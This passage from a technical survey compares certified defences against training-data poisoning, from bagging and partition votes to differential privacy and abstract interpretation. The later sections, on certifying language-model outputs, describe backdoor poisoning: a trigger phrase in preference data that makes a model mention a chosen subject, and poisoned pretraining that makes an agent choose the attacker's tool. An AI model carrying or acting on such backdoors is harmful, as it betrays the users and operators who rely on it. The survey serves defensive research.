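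The vote shares may be estimates. A defender can't train every model that the random draws could produce, so they train a sample and count its votes. There is a small chance that the sample is unrepresentative and the certified guarantee is too strong.

The guarantee may also apply to an average. The theorem of Ma and colleagues bounds the attacker's expected cost over all possible noise, so it doesn't guarantee how the model from any one training run will behave.

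| Method | Is the learner random? | Are the vote shares estimates? | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (Ma and colleagues) | Yes | The theorem uses no votes | An average over the noise |
| Differential privacy (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | The most probable prediction |
| Bagging and most other smoothing | Yes | Yes | The most probable prediction |
| Label smoothing for linear models | No | No | The prediction |
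| Majority vote and run-off election | No | No | The prediction |
| Abstract interpretation | No | No | The prediction |

Noise on the test input, which some defences add against triggers, makes even a partition vote an estimate.

### Estimating the vote

Suppose a defender trains 1,000 models on random subsamples, and all of them classify a message as spam. The true share of "spam" votes over all possible subsamples is probably close to 100%, but the defender can't prove from this sample that it is exactly 100%.

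Jia and colleagues calculate what the sample does prove with the Clopper-Pearson method, a technique from 1934 for putting limits on an unknown proportion. The defender first chooses a failure probability α. The lower limit is the share at which a vote at least as strong as the observed one would occur with probability α. If the true share is *p*, all *N* models agree with probability *p*<sup>N</sup>, so the lower limit for a unanimous vote is

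*p* = α<sup>1/N</sup>.

With 1,000 models and α = 0.001, this is 0.9931. The runner-up can have at most the remaining 0.0069.

The table shows the effect on the certified radius for subsamples of 100 from 60,000 training examples, using the simple bagging condition for replacements.

| Models, all in agreement | Proved vote share | Replacements certified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 339 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 406 |
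| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 413 |
| Exact vote shares | 1 | 414 |

Sampling reduces the radius more when the vote is less clear. If 900 of 1,000 models agree, the lower limit on the true share is 0.867 and the radius is about 274, compared with 305 if the defender knew the true share was 0.9. As Levine and Feizi point out, extra votes take a lot of computation because each one requires training another model. In smoothing for test images, an extra vote only requires classifying one more noisy copy.

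The choice of α matters much less than the number of models. With 1,000 unanimous models, cutting α from 0.1 to 0.0001 lowers the radius only from 411 to 403. Jia and colleagues also found in their experiments that certified accuracy changed little with α.

These figures assume the whole failure probability, α, is assigned to one class. In practice the defender uses the votes to decide which class leads, so the limits must hold for whichever class that is. Jia and colleagues therefore divide α by the number of classes. For 1,000 unanimous models, this lowers the proved share to 0.9924 and the radius to 405 with two classes, and to 0.9908 and 403 with ten.

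Sometimes the sample is not enough to establish which class is ahead. If the lower limit for the leading class is no higher than the upper limit for the runner-up, the method of Jia and colleagues abstains, returning neither a prediction nor a radius. With two classes, 1,000 models and α = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 553 votes to avoid an abstention. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure. A deployed spam filter would also need a rule for handling messages on which it abstains.

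Liu and colleagues use the same limits when they count the votes of their differentially private models. When they average the models' scores instead, the outcomes are no longer yes-or-no, so they give two other options, Hoeffding's inequality and a Bernstein bound. With 1,000 models and a 0.1% failure probability, Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower limit 0.059 below the observed average, even if all the models give the same score. The Bernstein bound is narrower when the scores vary little.

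### Ten thousand inputs

A failure probability of 0.001 usually applies to one input. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), which concerns smoothing for test inputs, interprets it as a chance below 0.1% that an attack exists within the certified radius. Strictly, 0.1% is the chance that the limit on the vote share is wrong. The certificate can still be true when the limit is wrong, because the true share may be high enough or no real attack may achieve the worst case.

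Over 10,000 test inputs, the expected number of wrong limits is at most ten, so certified accuracy would be too high by at most 0.1 percentage points on average. But the defender can't tell which limits are wrong. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of exactly 0.001, the chance that all 10,000 limits were right would be about 0.005%. In fact the same models vote on every input, so errors can occur together, and the number of wrong limits might range from none to dozens depending on the set of subsamples.

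Jia and colleagues solve this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability by the number of inputs. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. If each of 10,000 inputs has a failure probability of 0.0000001, the chance of any wrong limit is at most 0.001.

The correction reduces the radius only slightly. For a unanimous vote of 1,000 models in a two-class problem, the proved share falls from 0.9924 to 0.9833 and the radius from 405 to 394. With a million inputs, the radius would still be 389. Liu and colleagues' published algorithm instead uses the full 0.1% for each input, so its guarantee holds for each input separately, not for all of them together.

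The correction also requires the defender to choose the list of inputs before drawing the subsamples. A spammer who can test messages on the finished filter may find one for which the subsamples happened to be misleading. The correction covers such a message only if the list includes every message the spammer could have tried.

### The vote after an attack

Sampling matters again when the defender trains on poisoned data, because the certificate compares vote shares over all possible models and the defender has only some of them.

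For the unanimous two-class vote with a radius of 405, the certificate guarantees the leading class just over 50% of the true vote after 405 replacements. If an attack reduced its share to that level, 1,000 new models would split almost evenly, and the defender would probably abstain. After at most 298 replacements, the leading class keeps at least 60% of the true vote, and a sample of 1,000 models would give it the required 553 votes about 99.9% of the time. Certified accuracy measured on clean data can therefore overstate how often a finite set of models will return the right answer after an attack near the limit.

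Chen and colleagues consider certified robustness meaningful only for deterministic predictions, because a randomised method may give two different answers for the same input even without an attack. This seems too strict, because the most probable prediction is well defined and a defender can identify it with a known chance of error.

### Smoothing without sampling

The linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues avoids estimation. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a formula can bound the probability that random label flips change the prediction.

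The analytical method allows much larger radii than sampling. If labels are flipped at a rate of 0.4 and all 1,000 sampled two-class classifiers agree, the lower bound on the winning class's share is 0.9924, and the simple formula certifies only 21 flips. With the analytical method, Rosenfeld and colleagues report certified accuracies on MNIST 1/7 for up to 2,000 flips.

The analytical method involves probabilities so small that Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library. For flip rates below 0.0001, the method required too much computation.

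Sometimes the formula can't show that either class has more than half of the vote. The method still makes a prediction, but with a certified radius of zero, and the prediction may differ from the true majority vote over random flips. The certificate remains valid because a radius of zero doesn't cover any change to the data.

### What deterministic certificates assume

A deterministic certificate has no sampling error, but it applies only to a fully specified training procedure. For a partition vote, the proof requires every shard without poisoned data to produce the same model as before. Suppose 250 models split their votes 150, 60 and 40 among three classes, and ties go to the winner. The certified radius is then 45 insertions or deletions. If five models might change their votes when retrained on identical data, those five count against the 45, and the proof covers only 40 insertions or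 deletions.

Fixed random seeds remove most of this variation. Levine and Feizi use each shard's number as its seed. Sharing one random-number generator across all the shards would be unsafe, because an inserted example could make training on one shard use more random numbers. Training on every later shard would then start from a different point in the sequence and might produce a different model.

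The order of the data within a shard must also not depend on the other shards. Sorting each shard separately ensures this. An inserted image can change the order within its own shard, but the proof already counts that shard as compromised.

Even with the same seed and data order, training may not be exactly repeatable. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which can change how the results are rounded, so two runs can produce slightly different models. The defender has to use settings that prevent this.

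Abstract interpretation of neural network training has similar requirements. Sosnin and colleagues assume fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of training examples, so each guarantee holds for one random seed. They note that Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-Cert rely on the same assumptions. A defender who retrains with another seed needs a new certificate, which may have a different radius.

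In the exact method, a poisoned example must also take the same place in the same batch as the example it replaces. This is reasonable for replacements, but the certificate doesn't cover a spammer who inserts one report at the front of the dataset, because every later report then moves back one place and many batches change.

### Does partition voting require a special architecture?

Liu and colleagues argue that their method is more general than Deep Partition Aggregation, which they say "requires specific model architectures and a deterministic training process". Deep Partition Aggregation does require deterministic training, but it does not require specific model architectures.

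Levine and Feizi's theorem allows any base model that always makes the same predictions when trained on the same data. Their experiments used an ordinary convolutional network for images, linear classifiers on previously learned features, and a simple clustering rule. Liu and colleagues tested partition voting with the same architectures as their own method, including the standard image networks LeNet-5 and ResNet-18.

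Requiring deterministic training isn't a major restriction, because fixing the seed makes most random training procedures deterministic in principle. DP-SGD arguably limits the architecture more, because the defender has to freeze or avoid layers that normalise values across a batch.

Sosnin and colleagues also claim that voting methods rely on strong assumptions about model structure. This is true in that the defender has to deploy a vote instead of a single model, but the models that vote can be of any type.

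### What the attacker may know

None of the five families depends on keeping the learning algorithm secret. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume the attacker knows it perfectly, and their analytical certificate uses no random draws that could be kept secret. The other methods differ mainly in whether the attacker may also know the defender's random choices.

The guarantee from a partition vote or a run-off election holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, every seed and every trained model. The guarantee from the exact method of Sosnin and colleagues also holds if the attacker knows the starting parameters, the order of the data and the model after every update.

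Differential privacy allows almost as much. Ma and colleagues let the attacker know the full training set, the learner and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise that the defender actually draws. In the noisy toy filter, a margin of ten gives the most probable verdict a certified radius of nine. But if the spammer knows that the random number will be −8, they know that the noisy margin will be 2 and that three fake reports are enough to get the message through. The certificate is still true, because "spam" remains the most probable verdict over all possible noise, but it doesn't protect against a spammer who knows the noise in advance.

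Bagging and other sampled smoothing methods likewise require the attacker to choose the poisoned data without knowing the draws. This conflicts with the common practice of publishing code with a fixed seed so that others can repeat an experiment. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that, in smoothing for test inputs, a certificate is no longer justified if the attacker knows a fixed seed. The random-number generator must also be trustworthy, since an attacker who can tamper with it can change the noise distribution the proof relies on.

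A defender who can't keep the draws secret can instead calculate a certificate for the actual subsamples. Chen and colleagues show that this certificate must fail once the attacker can alter enough examples to affect the subsamples of more than half of the models. In the earlier MNIST example with 1,000 random subsamples, about 100 images are enough, whereas bagging with secret draws can certify up to 414 replacements.

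The paper's hash-based subsampling limits how many models each training example can affect. If an example can affect at most Γ of *G* models, the attacker needs more than *G*/(2Γ) examples to affect over half of them. (The paper prints the number of training examples in place of *G*, but the argument requires the number of models.) For 1,000 subsamples of about 100 MNIST images each, two hash functions are enough, so each inserted or deleted image affects at most two models. The attacker then needs at least 251 insertions or deletions to affect over half the models, even if they know the hash functions and seeds.

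## Which models and tasks can each family certify, and at what cost?

Bagging works with any learning algorithm, while partition votes and run-off elections work with any algorithm that always produces the same model from the same data. Their certificates are black-box, meaning the defender counts the models' predictions without analysing how the models learned. The defender can therefore train a better network on the same shards later, and the proof still applies.

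Differential privacy also lets the defender certify a prediction by counting votes, but only for models trained with a private algorithm such as DP-SGD, because the proof depends on clipping and noise. Abstract interpretation and label smoothing for linear regression are white-box methods, which analyse the learning algorithm. They don't need an ensemble, but each new type of model needs a new analysis. For example, the rules that bound a decision tree's splits can't bound a neural network's gradients. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* combines white-box analysis with voting by analysing each base model in a partition ensemble.

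### A classifier with its own vote

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a test input by majority vote among the most similar training examples, without training a model. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, showed that this vote already provides a certificate, whether it includes the *k* nearest examples or all examples within a fixed distance. Replacing one training example can at worst turn one vote for the leading class into a vote for the runner-up. The certified radius therefore comes from the same formula as in a partition vote, except that a replacement counts as one change instead of two.

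If 250 nearest neighbours vote 150, 60 and 40 for three classes and ties go to the leading class, the certificate covers 45 replacements. The same vote among 250 shards covers only 22. Rose and Oprea list the nearest-neighbour certificate as one against label flipping, but its theorem also covers inserted, deleted and arbitrarily altered examples.

With a fixed distance, the defender can also certify several predictions together. Suppose two test images have different predicted labels, each four votes ahead of its runner-up, and ties go to the leader. Three replacements can change either prediction by adding three votes for the runner-up and removing two from the leader. Changing both would require removing two examples of each predicted label, four in total, but three replacements remove only three, so at least one prediction stays the same.

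On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned images, this classifier's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than a partition vote's, with similar accuracy when there was no attack. Joint certification, which wasn't used for the other two methods, accounted for 15.1 points of each gap.

### Training runs and predictions

The table shows what each method requires and the largest model the named paper certified. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can supply features for other classifiers.

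| Method | Models it accepts | Training runs | Work for one prediction | Largest model certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Networks that don't normalise across a batch | 1,000 | One pass through each model | ResNet-18, with radii that are now unproven | Liu and colleagues (2023) |
| Bagging | Any | 1,000, each on a small subsample | One pass through each model | Classifier using features from an ImageNet network | Jia, Cao and Gong |
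| Label smoothing | Linear regression | 1 | A weighted sum and a search for the best bound | Linear classifier with 60,000 training examples | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Majority vote and run-off | Any with repeatable training | 20 or 500, each on one shard | One pass through each model for every token | Language model with 4 billion parameters | Ghitu and Wicker |
| Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours only | None | Comparison with every training example | Vote of 5,000 neighbours using CLIP features | Jia, Liu and colleagues |
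| Antidote | Decision trees | None in advance | 0.7 to about 800 seconds of analysis | Tree with three levels of splits | Drews and colleagues |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Networks trained with gradients | 1, with bounds on every parameter | One pass using intervals | Final layers of a network for retinal scans | Sosnin, Müller and colleagues |
| Exact mixed-integer programme | One linear layer | 1 solver run of up to an hour | Part of the solver run | Linear model with 320 training examples | Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues |

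Training more models does not necessarily take more compute. In a partition vote, each model sees only its own shard, so one pass through all the shards processes as many examples as one pass through the whole dataset. Ghitu and Wicker, in their experiments with 20 shards, trained each model for 250 steps, or 5,000 steps in total, and trained a single model for the same total as a comparison.

Other methods process more data. Bagging with 1,000 subsamples of 500 CIFAR-10 images processes ten times as many examples per pass as training a single model. Finite Aggregation with 1,600 models, each trained on a fiftieth of the data, processes 32 times as many. Training 1,000 differentially private models on the full dataset takes about 1,000 times as much computation as training one.

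A partition vote takes a lot of compute at prediction time, because every shard's model has to process every input. A 500-model ensemble does about 500 times the work of a single model on each input.

### Fewer examples for each model

Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 250 shards leaves 200 for each base model, or about 20 per class. The radius of a 250-model vote can't exceed 125. Raising that limit to 500 takes 1,000 shards, which leaves each model with 50 images, or five per class. Levine and Feizi's base models, trained on 50 images each, were right 23% of the time, compared with about 56% for Wang and colleagues' base models, which were trained on 1,000 each.

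Pretraining reduces the accuracy lost by splitting the data, because the base models no longer have to learn everything from their own shards. Ghitu and Wicker started from a language model with about a billion parameters and trained 500 copies on 100 examples each. Together, the copies chose the right software tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the original model. Jia, Liu and colleagues found that pretrained CLIP features also help nearest-neighbour classifiers, raising certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 43 percentage points when an attacker could poison 500 training images.

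The certificate then covers only the data used after pretraining. If an attacker poisons the pretraining data so that the original language model always chooses the attacker's tool for a certain request, all 500 copies may inherit this behaviour and vote for that tool. The certificate would have the largest possible radius, and it would be correct, because changing a few fine-tuning examples couldn't alter the result.

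For this reason, Jia, Liu and colleagues used hand-designed image features in their main comparison, and when they tested CLIP, they explicitly assumed it was clean. Extending a partition vote to the pretraining data would require splitting that data too and pretraining a separate model on each shard. Most defenders couldn't afford this, so they have to trust whoever supplied the pretrained model.

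### Game-playing policies and shared training

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on recordings of earlier behaviour. Each recording, or trajectory, lists the situations, actions and rewards in one episode, such as one round of a video game. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) hashed whole trajectories into 50 parts, trained a policy on each and let the policies vote on every action. One of its certificates guarantees that the action chosen in a given situation stays the same if an attacker inserts or deletes up to a stated number of trajectories, which can't exceed 25 with 50 policies.

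COPA's other certificate guarantees a minimum total reward for an episode. COPA finds the actions an attacker could cause at each step, follows every resulting path through the game and takes the lowest total reward. This requires a deterministic game. The number of paths grows so quickly that the calculation covered only the first 400 steps of Freeway, a road-crossing game that normally lasts 2,000. Adding up the votes from several recent steps strengthened the certificates in Freeway, where the best action rarely changes between steps, but often weakened them in Breakout.

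Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used 50 differentially private policies instead of a partition vote. Their method also handles continuous actions, such as how strongly to move a robot's joint, and games with an element of chance. If *J* is the average total reward without an attack, and rewards lie between 0 and *b*, the average after an attack is at least

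e<sup>−ε</sup>(*J* − *b*δ),

where ε and δ describe the privacy guarantee for the full number of permitted changes.

The 2025 paper reports that, on Freeway, the policy keeps at least half its reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages can't both refer to the paper's 976 trajectories, since 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The paper cites Liu and colleagues' 2023 work for its guarantee against several changes. If the 2025 paper uses the group-privacy formula that Saxena and colleagues found to be wrong, its radii are unproven too. The error would matter here because 7.17% of 976 is 70 trajectories, and a batch of 32 would contain more than two of them on average.

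In federated learning, many participants, such as hospitals or phone owners, train a shared model by computing updates from their own data and sending only those updates to a server. A malicious participant can therefore poison everything it contributes. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), by Xie and colleagues, applies differential privacy to this problem. According to Rose and Oprea, it studies a property similar to the one that Ma and colleagues certified, which limits how far an attacker can lower an expected cost. Ma and colleagues' theorem carries over if the privacy guarantee treats everything from one participant as a single example. At an ε of 0.1, a tenfold cut in the cost would then take at least 24 malicious participants instead of 24 poisoned examples, however much data each participant had.

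### Why text needs a different certificate

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Previous certificates for language models mostly covered classification. TextGuard, for example, uses shards and a majority vote to protect text classifiers against trigger words. In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker extended partition voting to generated text.

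If each token is treated as a separate prediction with its own radius, that radius holds only while the earlier tokens stay the same. Suppose an ensemble writes a four-token instruction and the tokens have radii of 9, 7, 3 and 8. With four changes, an attacker may be able to replace the third token. The models would then choose the fourth token after a different beginning, but its radius of 8 was computed from votes cast after the original one.

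Ghitu and Wicker therefore have the models generate one shared text. The models vote on a token, add the winner to the text and then vote on the next. As long as the number of changes is within the radius of every earlier token, the text so far stays the same and the next token's certificate applies. The radius of the whole passage is the smallest radius of any of its tokens, which is 3 in this example. If the models pick tokens at random, they must also use fixed seeds.

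This guarantee, which Ghitu and Wicker call stability, rules out any change to the text. It can fail over a harmless difference, such as advice that begins with "To" instead of "You". Their other guarantee, validity, rules out only specified harmful text, such as an instruction to mix bleach with ammonia. Validity is often more useful because a language model can phrase a safe answer in many ways.

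### How many changes force a particular word?

Suppose nine models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. Five choose "Sorry", four choose "I" and none choose "Sure", which loses all ties. One changed vote can put "I" ahead of "Sorry", so the stability radius is zero. But both words probably begin a refusal, and the defender mainly wants to prevent "Sure".

The cheapest attack always takes a vote from a word that is currently in the lead and gives it to "Sure".

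| Votes changed | "Sorry" | "I" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

An attacker needs four changes to make "Sure" win, so the validity certificate covers three. Comparing "Sure" with "Sorry" alone would give a radius of two, because "Sure" can overtake "Sorry" after three changes. But "Sure" must also beat "I", which has four votes.

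Targeted Partition Aggregation, Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, finds this number by lowering the leading word to the level of the second, then lowering both to the level of the third, and so on until the target wins. They say that, to their knowledge, no earlier work gives formal guarantees against targeted attacks. However, Wu and colleagues had already solved the same problem for actions. In COPA, an attacker who changes *K* votes can make a target *t* win only if

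Σ<sub>c≠t</sub> max(*n*<sub>c</sub> − *n*<sub>t</sub> − *K* + 1[a tie goes to *c*], 0) ≤ *K*,

where *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of votes for *c*. The target can gain at most *K* votes, and the attacker has to use the same *K* changes to bring every rival below its new total. For "Sure", the left-hand side is 5 when *K* is 3 and 3 when *K* is 4, so four changes are again the minimum. The claim to be first therefore holds for generated text, but not for partition votes in general.

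To certify against a harmful sentence, Ghitu and Wicker give the models the beginning of the sentence and calculate how many changes would force the next harmful token. They repeat this for each token and use the smallest result. This is cautious because an attacker who wants the complete sentence has to force every token, including the hardest one. However, the certificate covers only the exact wording, so a defender who rules out "mix bleach with ammonia" has to list "combine ammonia and bleach" separately to rule that out too.

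### Results for language models

Ghitu and Wicker tested certificates for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, such as one that sends a payment. They divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools among 500 shards and trained a model on each with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. For the median request, the certificate guarantees that the chosen tool stays the same after up to 248 insertions or deletions, about 0.5% of the training set. The most it could cover with 500 models is 249, so almost all of them must have agreed on these requests. The ensemble's accuracy was 67%, so some of the certified choices may be wrong.

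Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would take 0.3 seconds but require enough hardware for all 500. Training only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median number of changes needed to 163.

In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained three language models with one to four billion parameters on 20 shards of preference data. Each example in this data contains two answers and a label showing which is better. The table gives the average number of tokens certified, with the range across the three models. For stability, these are the opening tokens that can't change. For validity, they are the tokens of a specified unsafe answer that the attacker can't force.

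| Insertions or deletions | Stability, majority vote | Stability, run-off | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 to 6.3 | 8.0 to 8.3 | 20.5 to 25.4 |
| 5 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 3.2 to 4.5 | 18.5 to 21.8 |
| 9 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 8.2 to 9.2 |

The run-off's eight stable tokens are only a few words, and they are stable only against a single change. The validity results are stronger, but they depend on an exact list of unsafe answers.

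Ghitu and Wicker also calculated collective certificates, in which one attack must work on many prompts. With nine changes, the share of prompts whose first token the attacker couldn't force rose from between 26% and 55% to between 93% and 99%. For stability, the gain was at most about nine points. The printed formula for collective validity may explain the difference, because it lets the attacker use only shards that already vote for the harmful token, whereas the proof excludes exactly those shards. If the software contains the same reversal, the collective validity figures are far too high.

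The ensemble can vote on phrases of several tokens instead of single tokens, which reduces waiting. Five-token phrases gave similar guarantees to single tokens and cut the computation for validity to about a fifth. Longer phrases could weaken the guarantee, because models may express the same meaning in slightly different words and split the vote. Later phrases had larger radii than early ones, partly because the models often ended with the same standard refusal.

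Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after a trigger phrase. In the most successful cases, the attack worked 40% to 49% of the time on single models. It never worked more than 6% of the time on the ensembles. These results are empirical, because the attack poisons far more examples than a 20-model vote can certify against. The vote may not be the only reason for the improvement, since each model in the ensemble had only a twentieth as many training steps as the single model to learn the trigger.

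The tool-calling experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The preference experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO. The two experiments also differed in their tasks, data and number of shards, so they don't isolate the effect of the training method.

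As of early October 2026, no later paper appears to have certified generated text against poisoned training data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) comes closest, with a defence against attackers who reverse up to *K* preference labels. The defence either removes the *K* pairs that could affect training most or gives such pairs less weight. The paper proves a limit on how far the resulting gradients can differ from those of ordinary DPO on clean data, but this doesn't show which words the finished model will write.

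## Which family certifies the most on the same image benchmarks?

With the same base models, a run-off election usually certifies more test images than a majority vote. Published experiments don't settle whether either certifies more than bagging or DP-SGD, because they differ in their networks, ensemble sizes and ways of counting changes. All radii below are numbers of insertions and deletions unless otherwise stated.

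### Six ways to vote with one kind of network

Rezaei and colleagues made the most complete comparison of voting methods, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic sign. Every base model was a Network-in-Network, a fairly small convolutional network, trained with the same settings as in earlier work by Levine and Feizi and by Wang and colleagues.

They compared majority votes with run-offs for three kinds of ensemble: one model per shard, Finite Aggregation, and seed averaging. In seed averaging, which an anonymous reviewer suggested, each shard's vote comes from the averaged scores of *d* models.

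The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with 50 shards, using *d* = 16 for the two larger ensembles.

| Method | Base models (Network-in-Network) | CIFAR-10, radius 10 | CIFAR-10, radius 20 | GTSRB, radius 10 | GTSRB, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per shard, majority vote | 50 | 46.44% | 19.36% | 74.15% | 49.12% |
| One model per shard, run-off | 50 | 49.09% | 21.30% | 74.88% | 51.34% |
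| Finite Aggregation, majority vote | 800 | 48.85% | 19.90% | 74.66% | 47.52% |
| Finite Aggregation, run-off | 800 | 51.18% | 22.08% | 75.55% | 50.33% |
| Seed averaging, majority vote | 800 | 50.94% | 25.97% | 77.22% | 56.71% |
| Seed averaging, run-off | 800 | 52.71% | 27.47% | 77.84% | 57.97% |

MNIST is easier to learn from small shards, so the ensembles there used 1,200 shards and certified much larger attacks.

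| Method | Base models (Network-in-Network) | MNIST, radius 100 | MNIST, radius 300 | MNIST, radius 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per shard, majority vote | 1,200 | 92.11% | 77.12% | 32.42% |
| One model per shard, run-off | 1,200 | 92.38% | 79.43% | 37.15% |
| Finite Aggregation, majority vote | 19,200 | 92.75% | 78.91% | 31.97% |
| Finite Aggregation, run-off | 19,200 | 92.80% | 80.26% | 36.76% |
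| Seed averaging, majority vote | 19,200 | 92.55% | 80.23% | 41.32% |
| Seed averaging, run-off | 19,200 | 92.70% | 81.75% | 44.81% |

The run-off beats the majority vote in every pair of rows, and the gains are too large to come from the choice of random seed. Rezaei and colleagues trained the 50-model CIFAR-10 ensemble 16 times, and its certified accuracy at each radius had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. On average, the run-off added 1.4 points at radius 5, 2.7 at radius 10 and 2.9 at radius 15.

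With one model per shard, the largest gains in the paper's tables are 4.73 points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on GTSRB. The paper's text gives lower figures for CIFAR-10 (3.14) and GTSRB (3.18) because it reports the gains at the largest radius tested.

The run-off helps more when the base models are weak. Wang and colleagues report that going from 50 to 100 shards on GTSRB cut the base models' average accuracy from 74% to 35%. With the same change, the run-off's gain at radius 20 rose from 2.2 to 4.0 points. Weak models probably spread their first choices over more classes, which leaves more votes to use in the second round.

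Finite Aggregation helps mainly against small and medium attacks. To separate the effect of its certificate from that of training more models, Wang and colleagues applied both certificates to the same 1,600 CIFAR-10 models. The Finite Aggregation certificate gave a larger radius for 38% of test images, by an average of 1.18 changes. With 38,400 MNIST models, it gave a larger radius for 58% of images, by an average of about 18 changes. But at radius 500 on MNIST, Finite Aggregation certified slightly fewer images than the plain majority vote, despite using 16 times as many models.

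### The same training budget

A run-off with one model per shard takes no longer to train than a majority vote, so Rezaei and colleagues also compared it with Finite Aggregation, which takes longer. For CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, training the run-off's 250 models took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47.3 hours for the 4,000 models in Finite Aggregation.

| CIFAR-10, 250 shards | Base models | Radius 10 | Radius 20 | Radius 40 | Radius 60 |
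|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per shard, run-off | 250 | 46.14% | 37.90% | 23.16% | 12.39% |
| Finite Aggregation, majority vote | 4,000 | 46.52% | 37.56% | 21.99% | 11.09% |
| Seed averaging, majority vote | 4,000 | 45.45% | 36.41% | 21.93% | 11.82% |

In this setting, changing how the votes are counted improved certification more than training 16 times as many models, except at radius 10, where Finite Aggregation did slightly better.

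The paper also reports that on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, from radius 15 upwards, the run-off beats a Finite Aggregation ensemble with 32 times as many models. The lead at radius 15 is 36.04% to 36.03%, or one image in 10,000, which is effectively a tie. The run-off leads by 1.4 points at radius 20, while Finite Aggregation leads by 1.5 points at radius 5.

A defender who can train the extra models should still use a run-off, but which ensemble works best with it depends on the task. Seed averaging did best with 50 shards, but with 250 shards on CIFAR-10 and 4,000 models, Finite Aggregation with a run-off certified 26.38% at radius 40, compared with 25.49% for seed averaging with a run-off.

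### Where the 27-point gain comes from

The abstract of the run-off paper claims improvements of "around 12%-27%" over the previous state of the art. These figures compare seed averaging plus a run-off against Finite Aggregation plus a majority vote, so both the ensemble and the voting rule differ. The next table separates the two effects, keeping the number of models the same within each dataset.

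| Dataset and radius | Base models | Finite Aggregation, majority vote | Seed averaging, majority vote | Seed averaging, run-off | Part of the gain due to the run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 19,200 | 31.97% | 41.32% | 44.81% | 3.49 of 12.84 points |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 1,600 | 19.93% | 46.95% | 47.61% | 0.66 of 27.68 points |
| GTSRB, 22 | 800 | 35.54% | 48.61% | 49.33% | 0.72 of 13.79 points |

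Almost all of the largest gain therefore comes from replacing Finite Aggregation with seed averaging. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they report that the run-off itself adds up to 3.7 points to the boosted method.

The CIFAR-10 figure is also odd. Increasing the number of seeds per shard from 16 to 32 raised seed averaging's certified accuracy at radius 20 from 25.97% to 46.95%. Averaging more seeds normally brings smaller and smaller benefits, and in the paper's other experiments, doubling the number of seeds changed certified accuracy by less than one point. Random variation between training runs can't explain a jump of 21 points when the standard deviation is about 0.2. Rezaei and colleagues don't discuss the jump alongside their results. Until someone repeats the experiment, the figures for 16 seeds are a safer guide to what seed averaging can do.

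### Is partition voting better than bagging?

Wang and colleagues say that partition voting typically works better than bagging. They cite CIFAR-10, where Deep Partition Aggregation certifies more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20, while bagging certifies less than 40% and 25% respectively, with an error rate of 0.1%. Levine and Feizi also note that bagging's median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were smaller than theirs.

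Bagging's published radius counts a replacement as one change, whereas the partition vote counts it as two. The partition vote's figure for 10 arbitrary replacements is therefore its figure at radius 20, about 34%. Bagging's is "less than 40%", so it could be higher or lower than the partition vote's.

Converting bagging to insertions and deletions raises the same doubt. With subsamples of 500 CIFAR-10 images, as Jia and colleagues used, bagging needs a vote gap of 19.0 percentage points to certify 10 replacements. Under the exact condition for insertions, the same gap also certifies 17 insertions, and mixtures of insertions and deletions are easier to withstand. Bagging's result at radius 10 should therefore be compared with a partition vote's result at radius 17, which is between 34% and 44% for 250 shards.

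However, in the experiment by Jia, Liu and colleagues with 1,000 poisoned MNIST images, bagging's certified accuracy was 17.9 points higher than the partition vote's. The published accuracies therefore don't show that partition voting generally certifies more.

### The Fashion-MNIST result for DP-SGD

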